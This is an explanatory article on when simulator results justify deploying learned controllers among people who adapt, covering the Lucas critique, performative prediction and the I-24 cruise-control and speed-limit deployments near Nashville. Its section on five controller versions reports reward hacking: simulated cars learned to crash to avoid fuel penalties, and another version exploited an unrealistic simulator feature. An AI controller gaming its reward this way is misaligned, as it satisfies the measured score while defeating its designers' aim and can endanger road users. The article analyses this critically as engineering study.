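# When a simulation can justify deploying an AI controller among people who adapt to it

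## What a simulation can and cannot say about people who adapt

An AI controller is a computer system that repeatedly observes a situation and sets something in response, such as a speed limit, a price or a testing rule. Developers usually train or test these systems in a simulator, a computer model of the road, the power grid or the population, because mistakes in the real world cause harm. They then use good results to argue for deployment, reasoning that the controller worked in the model and the model resembles the world, so the controller should work in the world. Engineers rely on the same kind of argument for aircraft and robots.

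The argument is weaker when the controller acts on people. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that forecasts of social events differ in kind from forecasts of natural ones, because people respond to an authoritative economic forecast in ways that change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, recounts his argument and adds a traffic example. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to that route and make the prediction wrong. A controller does more than predict, so it can make this problem worse.

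### Terms

A motorway system that reads the traffic every minute and posts a new speed limit is a controller, and the rule it uses to choose a limit from the readings is its *policy*. An *open social system* is a system of people who can enter, leave or change what they do, and whose reactions the controller's designer does not determine. A city's commuters are an example, since they can change route and start or stop driving. *Adaptation* is any change in people's behaviour caused by the controller's presence or actions.

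An *agent-based model* simulates individuals who each follow rules of behaviour, and the overall outcome arises from their interaction. In a traffic model, for example, each simulated driver keeps a distance from the car ahead, and jams form even though the program has no rule for jams. *Reinforcement learning* trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes cruise controllers for a small share of the cars on a motorway, which learned in a one-lane simulator to damp the stop-and-go waves that waste fuel.

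The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between a controller's performance in the simulator and in the world. If a cruise controller cut fuel use by 10% in the simulator and by 4% on the road, the gap would be six percentage points. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes this gap from the mismatch between the two environments. It adds that a simulator cannot replicate the world exactly and does not need to, as long as the controller's performance carries over.

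*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) groups the causes of the gap between simulation and reality into four kinds: what the controller observes, what its actions do, how the situation changes from one step to the next, and whether the reward reflects the real aim. People can contribute to all four. For instance, *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) points out that most simulators let an action take effect at once, while real machinery is slow. A toll takes even longer to have an effect, because drivers have to hear about it first. The larger difference from robotics is that part of the gap appears only when the controller starts to act, because people adapt to it. An engineer can measure how slippery a floor is in advance, since reprogramming the robot doesn't change the floor.

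### Four premises

Anyone who argues from a simulated success to a deployment has to assume four things.

1. Fit: the simulator reproduces how people behave now.
2. Stability: the simulator's rules of behaviour still hold once the controller acts.
3. No exploitation: the policy that came out of training does not profit from the simulator's errors.
4. Margin: the error that remains is small beside the expected benefit, and the harm is bounded or reversible.

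Developers can check fit against records they already have. They calibrate the model by adjusting its parameters until the output matches observed data, and the more careful ones then test it on data they held back. Those records rarely help them judge stability unless they include an earlier, similar change. Exploitation depends on the policy as well as the simulator. A model that worked well for comparing three hand-written signal plans may fail when a learning algorithm searches through millions. Margin depends partly on a value judgement about how much harm is acceptable and to whom.

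### Two roads

A simulation can fit the data perfectly and still make a wrong forecast, as in this example with invented numbers. A town has 1,000 commuters and two roads. Road A takes 10 + *a*/50 minutes, where *a* is the number of drivers using it. Road B always takes 25 minutes. On a normal morning, 750 drivers take A and 250 take B. Road A then takes 10 + 15 = 25 minutes, the same as B, so nobody gains by switching.

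The town installs new signals on A, and the travel time there falls to 10 + a/100. Its simulator has learned that three quarters of the drivers take A, which reproduces the old traffic exactly. If that share stays fixed, A takes 17.5 minutes and 750 drivers save 7.5 minutes each, or 5,625 minutes in all. But A is now faster than B, so the drivers on B have a reason to switch. Once they all have, A takes 20 minutes and all 1,000 commuters save five minutes each, or 5,000 minutes in all. The forecast overestimated the total savings by 12.5% and wrongly predicted no savings for the drivers on B.

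Then the quicker road draws people who used to take the train, travel at another hour, or stay at home. When 500 of them have come, A takes 25 minutes again.

| What people can do in the model | Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Minutes on A | Minutes saved by the first 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing new | 750 | 250 | 17.5 | 5,625 |
| Change route | 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 5,000 |
| Change route, and 500 others join | 1,500 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

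Whether the signals have failed at that point depends on their purpose. The time saving is gone, but the town now serves 1,500 trips instead of 1,000, and the new drivers presumably prefer the drive to whatever they did before. A controller rewarded for minutes saved per trip would score zero, while one rewarded for trips served would score well.

All three versions of the model fit the morning traffic from before the signals equally well. No amount of data from that period would let us tell them apart, because no driver yet had a reason to change their behavior.

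### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into this problem half a century ago. Governments were using large statistical models, built from past relations between income, consumption, investment, wages and prices, to simulate measures they had not yet tried. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected to this use of the models but not to forecasting with them. In simplified notation, such a model computes the next state of the economy as F(y, x, b, u), where y is the present state, x is what the government sets, b is a list of fixed numbers that describe behaviour, and u is random shocks. To simulate a new measure, the analyst changes x and leaves b alone. But b summarises decisions that people based partly on what they expected the government to do. When the government changes its rule, those expectations change, and so does b.

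One of Lucas's examples concerns inflation and output. When suppliers see the price of their own good rise, they have to guess whether demand for it has grown or all prices are going up. They produce more only to the extent that inflation exceeds what they expected. While expected inflation stays constant, a statistician will find that higher inflation consistently goes with higher output. But if a government acts on this relation and permanently raises inflation, expected inflation rises too, and the extra output disappears.

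Successful forecasting is therefore no evidence that a model will stay accurate when policy changes. Lucas granted that the models forecast well over short periods, but held that the features behind this success were irrelevant to evaluating policies. He also rejected the hope that people adapt slowly enough for the old estimates to hold for a while, since consumers who hear that a tax surcharge is temporary change their spending at once. He thought outsiders may be able to predict how people respond to a rule that everyone has discussed and understood, but not how they respond to a series of unexplained decisions. That poses a difficulty for a controller whose policy is a neural network the public cannot inspect.

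The Lucas critique shows that behavioural rules can shift, but not how far they will. In the two-road town, holding routes fixed made the forecast wrong by an eighth of the true saving, while holding demand fixed made it entirely wrong. A better theory of behaviour does not exempt a model from the critique either. Economists responded to Lucas with models that derive people's decisions from their preferences and constraints, but a blog post, *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), argues that the critique applies to those models too.

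In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained simulated American households on consumer survey records from 2014 to 2018 and calibrated the surrounding economy on the years 2015 to 2019. The simulated distribution of household consumption for 2020 to 2024 fits well, overlapping with the observed one by 94.9%. The fit is weaker for changes in a household's behavior. The typical prediction error is 0.88 standard deviations for changes in consumption and 0.94 for changes in hours worked, where guessing the average change every time would score 1. A language model then tried out tax measures in this economy before choosing among them, and reached 10.29% higher simulated GDP under an epidemic shock than it did without the trial runs. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that responses to hypothetical measures have no observed ground truth. The 10.29% gain was measured only in the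 simulated economy, and it depends on how households respond to change, which the model predicts less accurately than the overall distribution of consumption.

*LLM Economist* (2025) has language models play taxpayers and vote periodically on who sets the taxes. The paper presents the votes as a way to mitigate the Lucas critique, since the rules then evolve along with the economy. The simulated taxpayers can react, but their votes cannot show whether they react as real taxpayers would.

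### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave machine learning its own account of the problem. The paper calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank charges more interest to an applicant it rates as risky, and the higher interest makes default more likely. The paper's central device is a map, D, from a model's parameters θ to D(θ), the distribution of the data an institution observes after deploying that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

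Write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss of model θ on a data point z. After deployment the expected loss is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The choice of θ affects PR through both the model's predictions and people's behaviour. A model is *performatively optimal* if it minimises PR, which evaluates each candidate on the data it would itself bring about. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if it minimises the expected loss on D(θ*), the data that θ* has already brought about. A developer who deploys a stable model, collects fresh data and retrains will get the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken a stable point to an echo chamber, because the model looks optimal on the data it brings about even when a better model exists.

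A biased coin shows how the stable model differs from the optimal one. A feature x is either +1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, so ε measures how strongly the prediction moves the outcome. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. A model fitted to data from before deployment has θ = 0.2. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), about 0.22, and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. The optimal θ is higher because a more extreme prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Similarly, a developer can lower a model's measured error by making the population more predictable.

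Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that some published forecast will come true as long as the outcome responds to forecasts without sudden jumps. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which repeated retraining finds such a point. The loss must be smooth, with constant β, and strongly convex, with constant γ, which roughly means that it curves upward at least that steeply around its minimum. A change of one unit in θ must also shift the population's data by at most ε, in a standard measure of distance between distributions. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was. Stable and optimal models then also lie within a distance proportional to ε/γ of each other.

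Without these conditions, retraining can fail to converge. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts ½ or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. With each retraining, the model's prediction then switches between 1 and 0, and it never settles. Drivers would cause this if they avoided any road reported as busy and crowded onto any road reported as clear.

Later work has loosened the requirements. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for non-convex losses, under a different assumption about how people respond. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) needs no assumption about the response. The developer runs a no-regret algorithm, one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and then picks at random among the models it has produced. This mixture is stable even when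 no single stable model exists or finding one is computationally intractable. Stability does not guarantee that the mixture performs well.

The nearest result for controllers is *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022), in which the deployed policy alters both the rewards and how one situation leads to the next. In its smallest example, a controller has two actions. Always taking the second is stable and earns ½ per step. Taking the first a quarter of the time makes the second more rewarding and earns ½ + ε/8, but retraining from the stable policy would never find this better policy. The paper proves that retraining converges if people respond smoothly and the objective includes a large enough penalty against extreme policies. The required penalty grows with 1/(1 − g)⁴, where g is the discount factor, the weight on the next step's reward relative to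 this one's. At g = 0.99 that factor is 100 million, so the guarantee mostly covers controllers that give little weight to future rewards or people who hardly respond. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) extends the theory to populations that adapt gradually. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for the optimal policy, arguing that all earlier work had aimed only for stable ones.

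These theorems describe deployed models. Each round of retraining needs data from D(θ), which only people living under θ can supply. A simulator could replace those people only if it already contained the right D, which is what the stability premise assumes. The basic theory also assumes that D is fixed, so the same model produces the same data whenever it runs. That assumption may fail if drivers learned a shortcut under last year's controller.

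### Optimisers and the errors they find

So far the simulator has been wrong only about the size of an effect. In training, its errors can also change which policy the optimiser chooses. Suppose the town can afford only one scheme, either the signals on A or an improvement that cuts road B from 25 minutes to 19. With routes frozen, the signals save 5,625 minutes and the improvement saves 6 × 250 = 1,500, so the optimiser chooses the signals, even if the simulator reproduces present traffic perfectly. But if drivers can change routes, the improvement draws some of them from A to B until both roads take 19 minutes, with 450 drivers on A and 550 on B. Everyone then saves six minutes, or 6,000 in total, compared with 5,000 for the signals, which makes the improvement the better scheme.

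*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if it makes this kind of reversal, ranking one policy above another when the world ranks them the other way round. Its main theorem shows that if the candidates include all the small variations on some policy, a simulator either orders every pair as the world does or gets at least one pair backwards, unless all policies score the same. This holds even if the search covers only nearly optimal policies, though according to the paper, small and rare reversals are unlikely to matter in practice.

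An optimiser searches for high scores, and some high scores are errors in its favour, so it finds reversals more often than random sampling would. In one motorway project, simulated cars crashed because doing so saved fuel. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) explains why high average accuracy doesn't prevent this. A model can be 99% accurate and still fail on a single crucial transition that the policy learns to visit repeatedly. The paper proposes building simulators to minimise the gap between simulated and real value under the worst policy that an adversary can find. On control tasks, this cut prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered. However, the method needs real data from the situations an exploiting policy would reach. More laboratory time can provide that data for a robot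 arm, but collecting it for commuters means trying the exploit on them.

Exploitation is a risk, but it does not always happen. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found small differences between predicted and actual returns for a controller that swings up a simulated two-link pendulum, which does not adapt to the controller as people do. The paper attributes the small differences to the controller planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which gave errors little time to build up.

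### How much error is too much

The *simulation lemma*, a basic result in reinforcement learning, puts a number on this build-up. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1 and let the discount factor be g, so that a policy's total value is at most 1/(1 − g). Let e be the simulator's error per step in total variation, the largest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next situation. A single misplaced step can cost at most e times the value of the whole future, g·e/(1 − g). The mistake can recur at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − g). For any one policy, the gap between its value in the simulator and in the world is therefore at most

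g·e/(1 − g)².

With g = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the bound is 99 on a scale that ends at 100, so it rules out almost nothing even though the simulator is right about 99% of what happens next. To bring the bound down to about 1, e would have to fall to 0.0001.

The bound overstates the danger because it counts the same misplaced probability many times. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the exact worst case, 1/(1 − g) − 1/(1 − g(1 − e)), which is 49.7 for the same numbers. An example with two situations reaches this worst case. The good situation earns 1 per step, and the bad one earns 0 per step and is permanent. If the simulator always stays in the good situation, but the real world has a 1% chance per step of moving to the bad one, the simulator predicts a total of 100 when the real total is about 50. Even the exact bound still allows a large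 loss, because the policy that does best in the simulator can fall short of the best real-world policy by up to twice the gap.

A shorter horizon helps a good deal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the exact bound to calculate a safe horizon, the furthest a controller can look ahead with no risk of a reversal above a chosen size. For an error of 1% and a tolerance of one step's full reward, the safe horizon is 11 steps, which is 11 minutes for a signal controller that acts every minute and 11 days for a testing rule that changes daily.

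This is the worst case, in which the errors all point in the same direction and nothing ever corrects them. Real errors partly cancel, a morning rush starts afresh each day, and a controller that keeps observing can respond to what it did not foresee. An empty guarantee therefore doesn't mean the controller will fail, but the case for deploying it has to draw on other evidence, chiefly measurements of the error's size and direction. Those measurements have to come from people under the controller, because the lemma's e is the error after they have adapted, and an estimate from older records may be far too low.

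The two-situation example also shows why reversibility belongs in the margin premise. A 1% slip halves the value only because the bad situation is permanent. If it lasted ten steps on average, the loss would be about 8 out of 100.

The benefits need to be estimated with the same care. Suppose the signals on road A cost the town the equivalent of 2,000 minutes a day. If the planners are wrong about route choice, the scheme still saves 5,000 minutes, well above its cost. An error about newcomers matters more, because 300 extra drivers would reduce the original commuters' saving to 2,000 minutes, and any more would put the scheme at a loss unless the town also counts the new trips as a benefit.

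## One hundred learned cruise controllers on a Nashville motorway

In November 2022 a research consortium spent a week testing 100 cars with experimental cruise control in the morning rush on Interstate 24, near Nashville, Tennessee. The project, called CIRCLES, was testing whether a few well-driven cars could smooth the traffic behind them. Its goal was to make motorway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025). Nearly all the cars were Nissan Rogues, and their controller had been trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The commuters around them had not agreed to take part and could overtake, cut in or stay at home.

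### Waves on a single lane

On a crowded road, a driver who brakes slightly makes the next driver brake a little harder, and so on until cars further back stop. This stop-and-go wave travels backwards through the traffic, and every car that passes through it burns fuel getting back up to speed. A driver can weaken the wave by leaving a larger gap and letting it shrink when the cars ahead slow down. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe an earlier experiment in which 21 people drove round a circular track until waves formed. When a controller took over one of the cars, fuel use fell by 20% to 40%. However, a small circular track overstates the method's benefit because waves are more frequent there. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, put the waves on such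 tracks at about seven per mile, roughly ten times as many as on a real motorway.

The CIRCLES team drove an instrumented car along 14.5 km of I-24 and trained mainly on 60 westbound recordings, 8.8 hours of driving in all. In the simulator, a lead car replays one of these recordings on a single lane, followed by a controlled car and then a line of simulated human drivers. The team chose this over simulating the whole motorway, which would have required calibrating lane changes, road conditions and thousands of interacting vehicles, and would have made each training run slow.

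The human drivers obey the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how people follow the car ahead:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + v·T + max(0, v·Δv) / (2√(a·b))

Here v is the driver's speed, s is the gap to the car ahead, and Δv is how fast that gap is closing. On an empty road, a car starts off at the maximum acceleration a, which the team set to 1.3 m/s². The term (v/v₀)^δ reduces the acceleration to zero as the car approaches its desired speed v₀, here 35 m/s, or 126 km/h. With δ = 4, the reduction stays small until the car is going fairly fast. The last term makes the driver brake when the gap is too small compared with the desired gap s\*. The desired gap is the sum of the standstill gap s₀ of two metres, the distance the car covers in T = 1.24 seconds, and an extra allowance when the driver is closing in. This allowance depends on the comfortable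 braking rate b of 2 m/s².

With these numbers, a driver following at a steady 20 m/s settles about 28 metres behind the next car. If that car suddenly slows by 2 m/s, the desired gap jumps from 27 to 39 metres and the driver brakes at 1.3 m/s².

The team chose parameters that make the line of cars *string-unstable*, which means that a disturbance grows as it passes from car to car. Disturbances grow in real traffic too, but how fast they grow in the simulation also determines how much a smoothing controller can gain. The team set the model's random variation to zero, so all the simulated followers drive identically. The formula also has no term for impatience, so a simulated driver will follow a slow car indefinitely, even when there is a long empty stretch ahead of that car.

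On a real motorway, other drivers can change lanes and take the empty space ahead of a controlled car. Ji and colleagues note that smoothing a wave can require a gap of up to 0.2 miles (about 320 metres), and that in earlier field experiments other drivers cut into such gaps while those behind tailgated. A cut-in removes the buffer and may force the controlled car to brake, which can start a new wave. The CIRCLES team therefore added a data-based model of lane changes to test how well the controllers coped. But the simulator still had no neighbouring lanes, so cars that left the lane could not slow traffic in the next one, and its lead car never reacted to anything behind it.

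### Five versions of a controller

The first controller set the car's acceleration directly. It observed its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and its reward consisted only of penalties for fuel use and harsh acceleration. Jang and colleagues explain that the simulated cars learned to crash to avoid penalties, presumably because a crashed car stops incurring them. The cars also left very large gaps to save fuel.

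For version 2, the team added to the reward a fixed bonus for every time step and a penalty for leaving a permitted range of gaps. The controller now also observed the limits of that range. The crashes continued, and most of the trained policies made fuel economy worse. Some saved fuel for the controlled car but not for the traffic as a whole, whose fuel use the reward did not measure.

Version 3 corrected this by counting the fuel used by the controlled car and the 24 human-driven cars behind it. The team also lengthened the training horizon and let the controller observe the leader's recent speeds. The crashes stopped, and fuel economy across the simulated traffic improved by 20%. However, the controller now kept the largest gap the rules allowed. A large gap has almost no downside on a single lane, where no one can cut in, so the policy was benefiting from the simulator's least realistic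 feature.

Version 4 added a small penalty for the size of the gap. It also added target speeds from a central *speed planner*, a server that estimates traffic further down the road. The gaps became reasonable and the simulated gain rose to 23%.

Version 5, the one used on the road, adjusted the speed and gap settings of the car's own adaptive cruise control, as a driver does with the buttons on the steering wheel. It no longer controlled acceleration directly, and its input no longer included the exact distance to the car ahead, only whether a car was there. The team accepted this loss of control because it let them equip nearly 100 cars instead of a few and left braking to the manufacturer's safety functions. The simulated gain was again 23%.

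Accurate fuel models could have led to another exploit. They have jumps where the car changes gear, and an optimiser can learn an uneven way of driving that suits one car's gears. To prevent this, the team trained on smooth polynomials that estimate fuel use from speed, acceleration and road gradient. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these polynomials stay within 4% of the detailed models on flat roads.

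The crashes were easy to catch because anyone watching the simulation could see them. The large gaps version 3 left between cars are more worrying. They looked like careful driving and scored well, and rejecting them required facts about real motorways that were not in the simulator.

### What the simulator promised

Before the test, the team compared 12 vehicle controllers, each with two versions of the speed planner, in runs where 4% of the cars were controlled. The policy they chose combined two neural networks, one for speeds below 60 mph and one for higher speeds. The table gives its results against traffic with only human drivers, and the ranges cover the two planners.

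| Scenario | What happens on the simulated road | Fuel saved per mile | Throughput | Average speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shockwave | The lead car replays stop-and-go driving | 17–23% | +2 to +3% | −2% |
| Bottleneck | One stretch gets slower as it fills up | 3% | +15% | +9% |
| Free flow | The lead car drives fast throughout | 0% | +2% | 0% |

In a further run, which replayed congested traffic recorded on I-24, fuel economy improved by 9.1%.

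The savings differ so much because the controller saves fuel by removing waves. Free flow has no waves to remove, while the shockwave scenario consists almost entirely of them. The controller mainly helps more cars get through the bottleneck, where traffic crawls at about 12 mph with or without it. The low-speed network on its own saved up to 8% there. It also saved 25% to 29% in free flow, but only by slowing traffic by about 30%, so the team switched to the other network above 60 mph.

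Each scenario tested the controllers on a single lead-car trajectory. That is enough to rank them, but not to forecast their effect on an average morning, which depends on the mix of traffic conditions. Ji and colleagues later estimated that mix from nine weeks of weekday mornings on the same motorway in 2024. They reconstructed more than 500,000 trips from recorded traffic speeds and, for each one, calculated a smoother drive that took the same time, never overtook the original car and never fell more than 0.1 miles behind it. For passenger cars, this cut carbon dioxide by 9.8% to 14.1%, depending on the lane, and in their model fuel use falls by the same percentage. The saving on individual days ranged from about 2.5% to 17.5%. It almost vanished in very slow traffic, much as it did in the simulated bottleneck.

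Ji and colleagues' calculation smooths every trip with full knowledge of what lies ahead, which a controller on the road doesn't have. The two projects use different fuel models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the shockwave result describes an unusually favourable situation. It also makes the 10% goal look ambitious, because reaching it would require achieving most of the saving that Ji and colleagues found possible.

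### The test week

The consortium trained 170 drivers, many of them students, security guards and delivery drivers. They drove loops through the morning rush in assigned lanes and were told to switch the controller on whenever they were in those lanes. The team split the fleet between two routes because 100 cars turning round at the same exit might have caused a jam. A set of 276 cameras recorded every vehicle along 4.2 miles of the road. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (2025) uses the same cameras to study a learned speed-limit system.

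On Monday 14 November more than 80 Nissans drove with their ordinary cruise control, and five ran the learned controller, which revealed a series of faults. The cars responded late to commands, and the speed planner sent default values or nothing. When a car came to a full stop, its speed setting jumped to 59 mph. The controller was meant to work only westbound, the direction of the morning jam, but the software did not reliably detect which way the cars were going. It checked whether a car's latitude was increasing, and in standing traffic small GPS errors could make a westbound car seem to be moving the other way.

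Bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday, while eight cars tested repairs. On Wednesday more than 80 cars ran the learned controller. At some locations the software now mistook eastbound for westbound, and the planner's server went offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday the server responded slowly or not at all, because each request had come to need too much computation. By Friday the team had stored the planner's answers in advance, which made requests over 100 times faster. All 100 cars ran the learned controller that day, and the log lists no faults. The final direction check compared each car's position with a map of the road and took a vote among the last ten comparisons.

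These faults arose in the server, the data link and the GPS receiver, which the simulator left out or assumed to work. The commercial feed that supplied the planner's traffic data also ran about three minutes late. The consequences stayed small because the team had built in safeguards. The car's own cruise control kept its distance from the vehicle ahead, a person sat at the wheel, and a limiter held the speed setting between 20 and 73 mph and close to the car's recent speed. These safeguards are a good reason to run the experiment, but they are not evidence that the controller saves fuel.

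### Measuring an effect without a counterfactual

To measure the fuel saving, the researchers would have needed to know how much fuel the same traffic would have used without the controlled cars. They could not work this out by comparing days, because traffic on I-24 varies too much from one morning to the next. Jang and colleagues show that speeds were less sharply divided between fast and slow on Friday than on Tuesday, which they treat as the day without controlled cars. But they acknowledge that Tuesday's weather may have affected the data, and they logged eight experimental cars on the road that day. Switching the whole fleet on and off at random times would have given a fairer comparison.

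They then compared vehicles within each morning. For every vehicle on the road between 7 and 9 a.m. from Wednesday to Friday, they measured the distance to the nearest car ahead with an active controller and grouped the results in steps of 50 metres. If the controllers smooth traffic, the vehicles close behind them should drive more evenly than those further back.

The data show this pattern, with both speed variation and estimated fuel use per second rising with distance behind a controlled car. For an hour of Friday's traffic, Jang and colleagues measured how widely speeds and accelerations were spread among the slower traffic. Their measure was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.40 for those between 300 and 600 metres. The measure grows with the square of the area the data cover on a plot of speed against acceleration, so that area was about 16% smaller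 for the closer vehicles.

This pattern could appear in several ways even if the controllers had no effect. Cars are closer together in dense traffic, so measurements taken near a controlled car come more often from slow, dense traffic, where speeds can vary less. The controlled cars also kept to certain lanes, and their drivers decided when to switch the controller on. If drivers tended to switch it off in difficult traffic, the traffic behind active controllers would look smooth for that reason alone.

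The fuel result has a separate problem, because it measures fuel per second and average speed also rose with distance. A car that travels at 10 m/s and burns 1.0 gram per second uses less fuel per second than one that travels at 12 m/s and burns 1.1, but it uses more per kilometre, 100 grams against 92. Drivers pay for fuel by the trip, and the simulated results were per mile, so the road test gives no number comparable to them. The fuel estimates also come from the same family of models that the team used in training, so an error in those models could affect both the simulation and the road result.

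Other errors can make the comparison underestimate the effect. For example, a car 500 metres behind an active controller may be driving in traffic that the controller has already smoothed.

Lee and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence by following individual waves. On Wednesday at about 7 a.m., a wave weakened as it passed two active cars, grew as it passed four inactive ones, and weakened again when it met several active cars. Comparing a wave with itself removes many of the differences between one place and another. Lee and colleagues present this as an anecdote, but it would be strong evidence if the same thing happened in hundreds of waves that nobody had picked by hand. They also point to a patch of high fuel use on Wednesday where all the controllers were off. That could mean that traffic gets worse without the controllers, or that drivers switch them off when traffic is bad.

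Monday's fleet is a useful check because more than 80 cars drove that morning with ordinary cruise control. If traffic was also smoother close behind those cars, the learned controller cannot be the only cause of the pattern later in the week.

Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and give no percentage for the fuel saved on the road. In a table, Ji and colleagues credit a learned controller from Jang's team with a 12% to 16% reduction in carbon dioxide in field data, but the table does not include the baseline. The evidence from the test week makes some smoothing plausible but is too weak to confirm the simulated 9%, let alone a higher figure.

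### Three mornings of adaptation

The large fleet used the learned controller on only three mornings, and surrounding drivers had little chance to recognise it because a controlled Nissan looks much like any other from behind. The recordings can still show how people react within seconds. A researcher could test the simulator's weakest assumption directly by comparing how often drivers cut in ahead of active and inactive cars in the same lane and at the same speed.

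The experiment could not detect slower forms of adaptation. Regular commuters might learn to spot the cars that leave large gaps and routinely use those gaps. If the road became faster or more pleasant, it could attract new drivers, like the quicker road in the two-road town. Such changes take weeks or months, and the cameras could hardly have traced them to individuals, because the average recorded track covers 311 metres and 18 seconds. The controller also changed as the team repaired faults every night between Wednesday and Friday, so the pooled data do not describe people's response to one fixed system.

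The clearest adaptation came from the hired drivers. Lee and colleagues report that the controllers were active 38% of the time on Wednesday and 78% on Thursday, partly because drivers had grown more comfortable with them. They also credit more reliable traffic information, though this is hard to reconcile with the server trouble that Jang and colleagues report for the same day. Controlled cars in the simulator are always under control, but drivers paid to use the system on the road left it off for most of Wednesday morning. Private owners could leave it off every day, and they might well do so if it made them drive more slowly than the car in the next lane.

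## Speed limits and traffic signals trained in a simulator

Since 8 March 2024, another learned controller has set the speed limits shown on 67 overhead gantries along 17 miles of I-24, a stretch that carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. It made 70 million decisions in its first year, according to CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*. Unlike in the 100-car test, drivers cannot switch the controller off, but they can ignore its speed limits.

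Variable speed limits warn drivers of a queue before they can see it, so they slow down in steps instead of braking hard when they reach it. Road agencies have used them since the 1960s, nearly always with hand-written rules. The I-24 signs also started with a rule-based system, which went live on 20 June 2023 and posted limits close to the measured traffic speed. The learned controller replaced it eight and a half months later.

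### Training for drivers who ignore the signs

Every 30 seconds, a single neural network picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each sign, using data local to that sign. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, the 2025 paper on the system, describes five inputs: the traffic speed and occupancy (the share of time that vehicles cover the sensor) just past the sign, the same two readings for the next sign upstream, and the limit intended for the next sign downstream. The network sets the signs in order, starting with the one furthest down the road, so each choice can allow for what drivers will see next.

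In training, the reward was a weighted sum of three terms:

r = w₁ · adaptability + w₂ · safety + w₃ · mobility

The adaptability term penalises a high limit over congested traffic. The safety term rewards lowering the limit smoothly across neighbouring signs before a queue, and the mobility term rewards a high limit when traffic allows one. All three depend largely on whether the posted limits suit the traffic, and less on whether drivers obey them. The simulator therefore has to reproduce how queues form and spread, but the policy depends less on correctly modelling how drivers react to signs.

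The Tennessee Department of Transportation (TDOT) had planned to develop the system from field data. Supply and construction problems delayed the signs and sensors until June 2023 (TDOT, 2025), so the developers, led by Vanderbilt University, began with a simulator. They trained the network on seven miles of simulated motorway, with eight signs half a mile apart before a busy on-ramp. In the first hour of each run, 1,850 vehicles per lane arrived on the main road and a queue built up. In the second hour, the flow halved and the queue eased.

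The team assumed that only 5% of drivers would comply with the limits. The effective rate could be much higher, because anyone stuck behind a compliant car has to slow down too. Still, the low figure kept the network from learning a strategy that works only if drivers obey them.

The team then tested the network on a simulated copy of the full 17 westbound miles, with 34 signs, several bottlenecks and a range of compliance rates. *MARVEL* (Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2023) reports that the network improved safety by 63.4% compared with no control, and mobility by 58.6% compared with the rule-based system. The safety objective is to even out speeds along the road, so the 63.4% is not a predicted reduction in crashes.

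*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) measured the mismatch between simulated and real data using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that would turn one set of values into the other. If every simulated speed were 5 mph too high, for example, the distance would be 5 mph. The paper shows the distances as a heatmap but gives no numbers in the text, so the size of the mismatch is hard to judge. One known difference is that real and simulated sensors report at different intervals.

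### Masks, guards and live tests

When a sequence of signs warns of a slowdown, US rules let the speed limit fall by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next. Training encourages the network to follow this rule but cannot guarantee it, so the team added *action masking*, which removes forbidden options before the network chooses. If the next sign downstream will show 40, the network can pick 30, 40 or 50 but not 60 or 70.

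Three *safety guards* then correct the network's choice where necessary:

- Speed matching keeps the limit near the actual traffic speed. If the network chooses 30 while traffic moves at 43 mph, the guard posts 50, provided the step-down rule allows it. It makes a similar correction when the network chooses 70 over dense traffic.
- The maximum-limit guard lowers any choice above the legal maximum for that stretch, which is 55 or 65 mph in some places.
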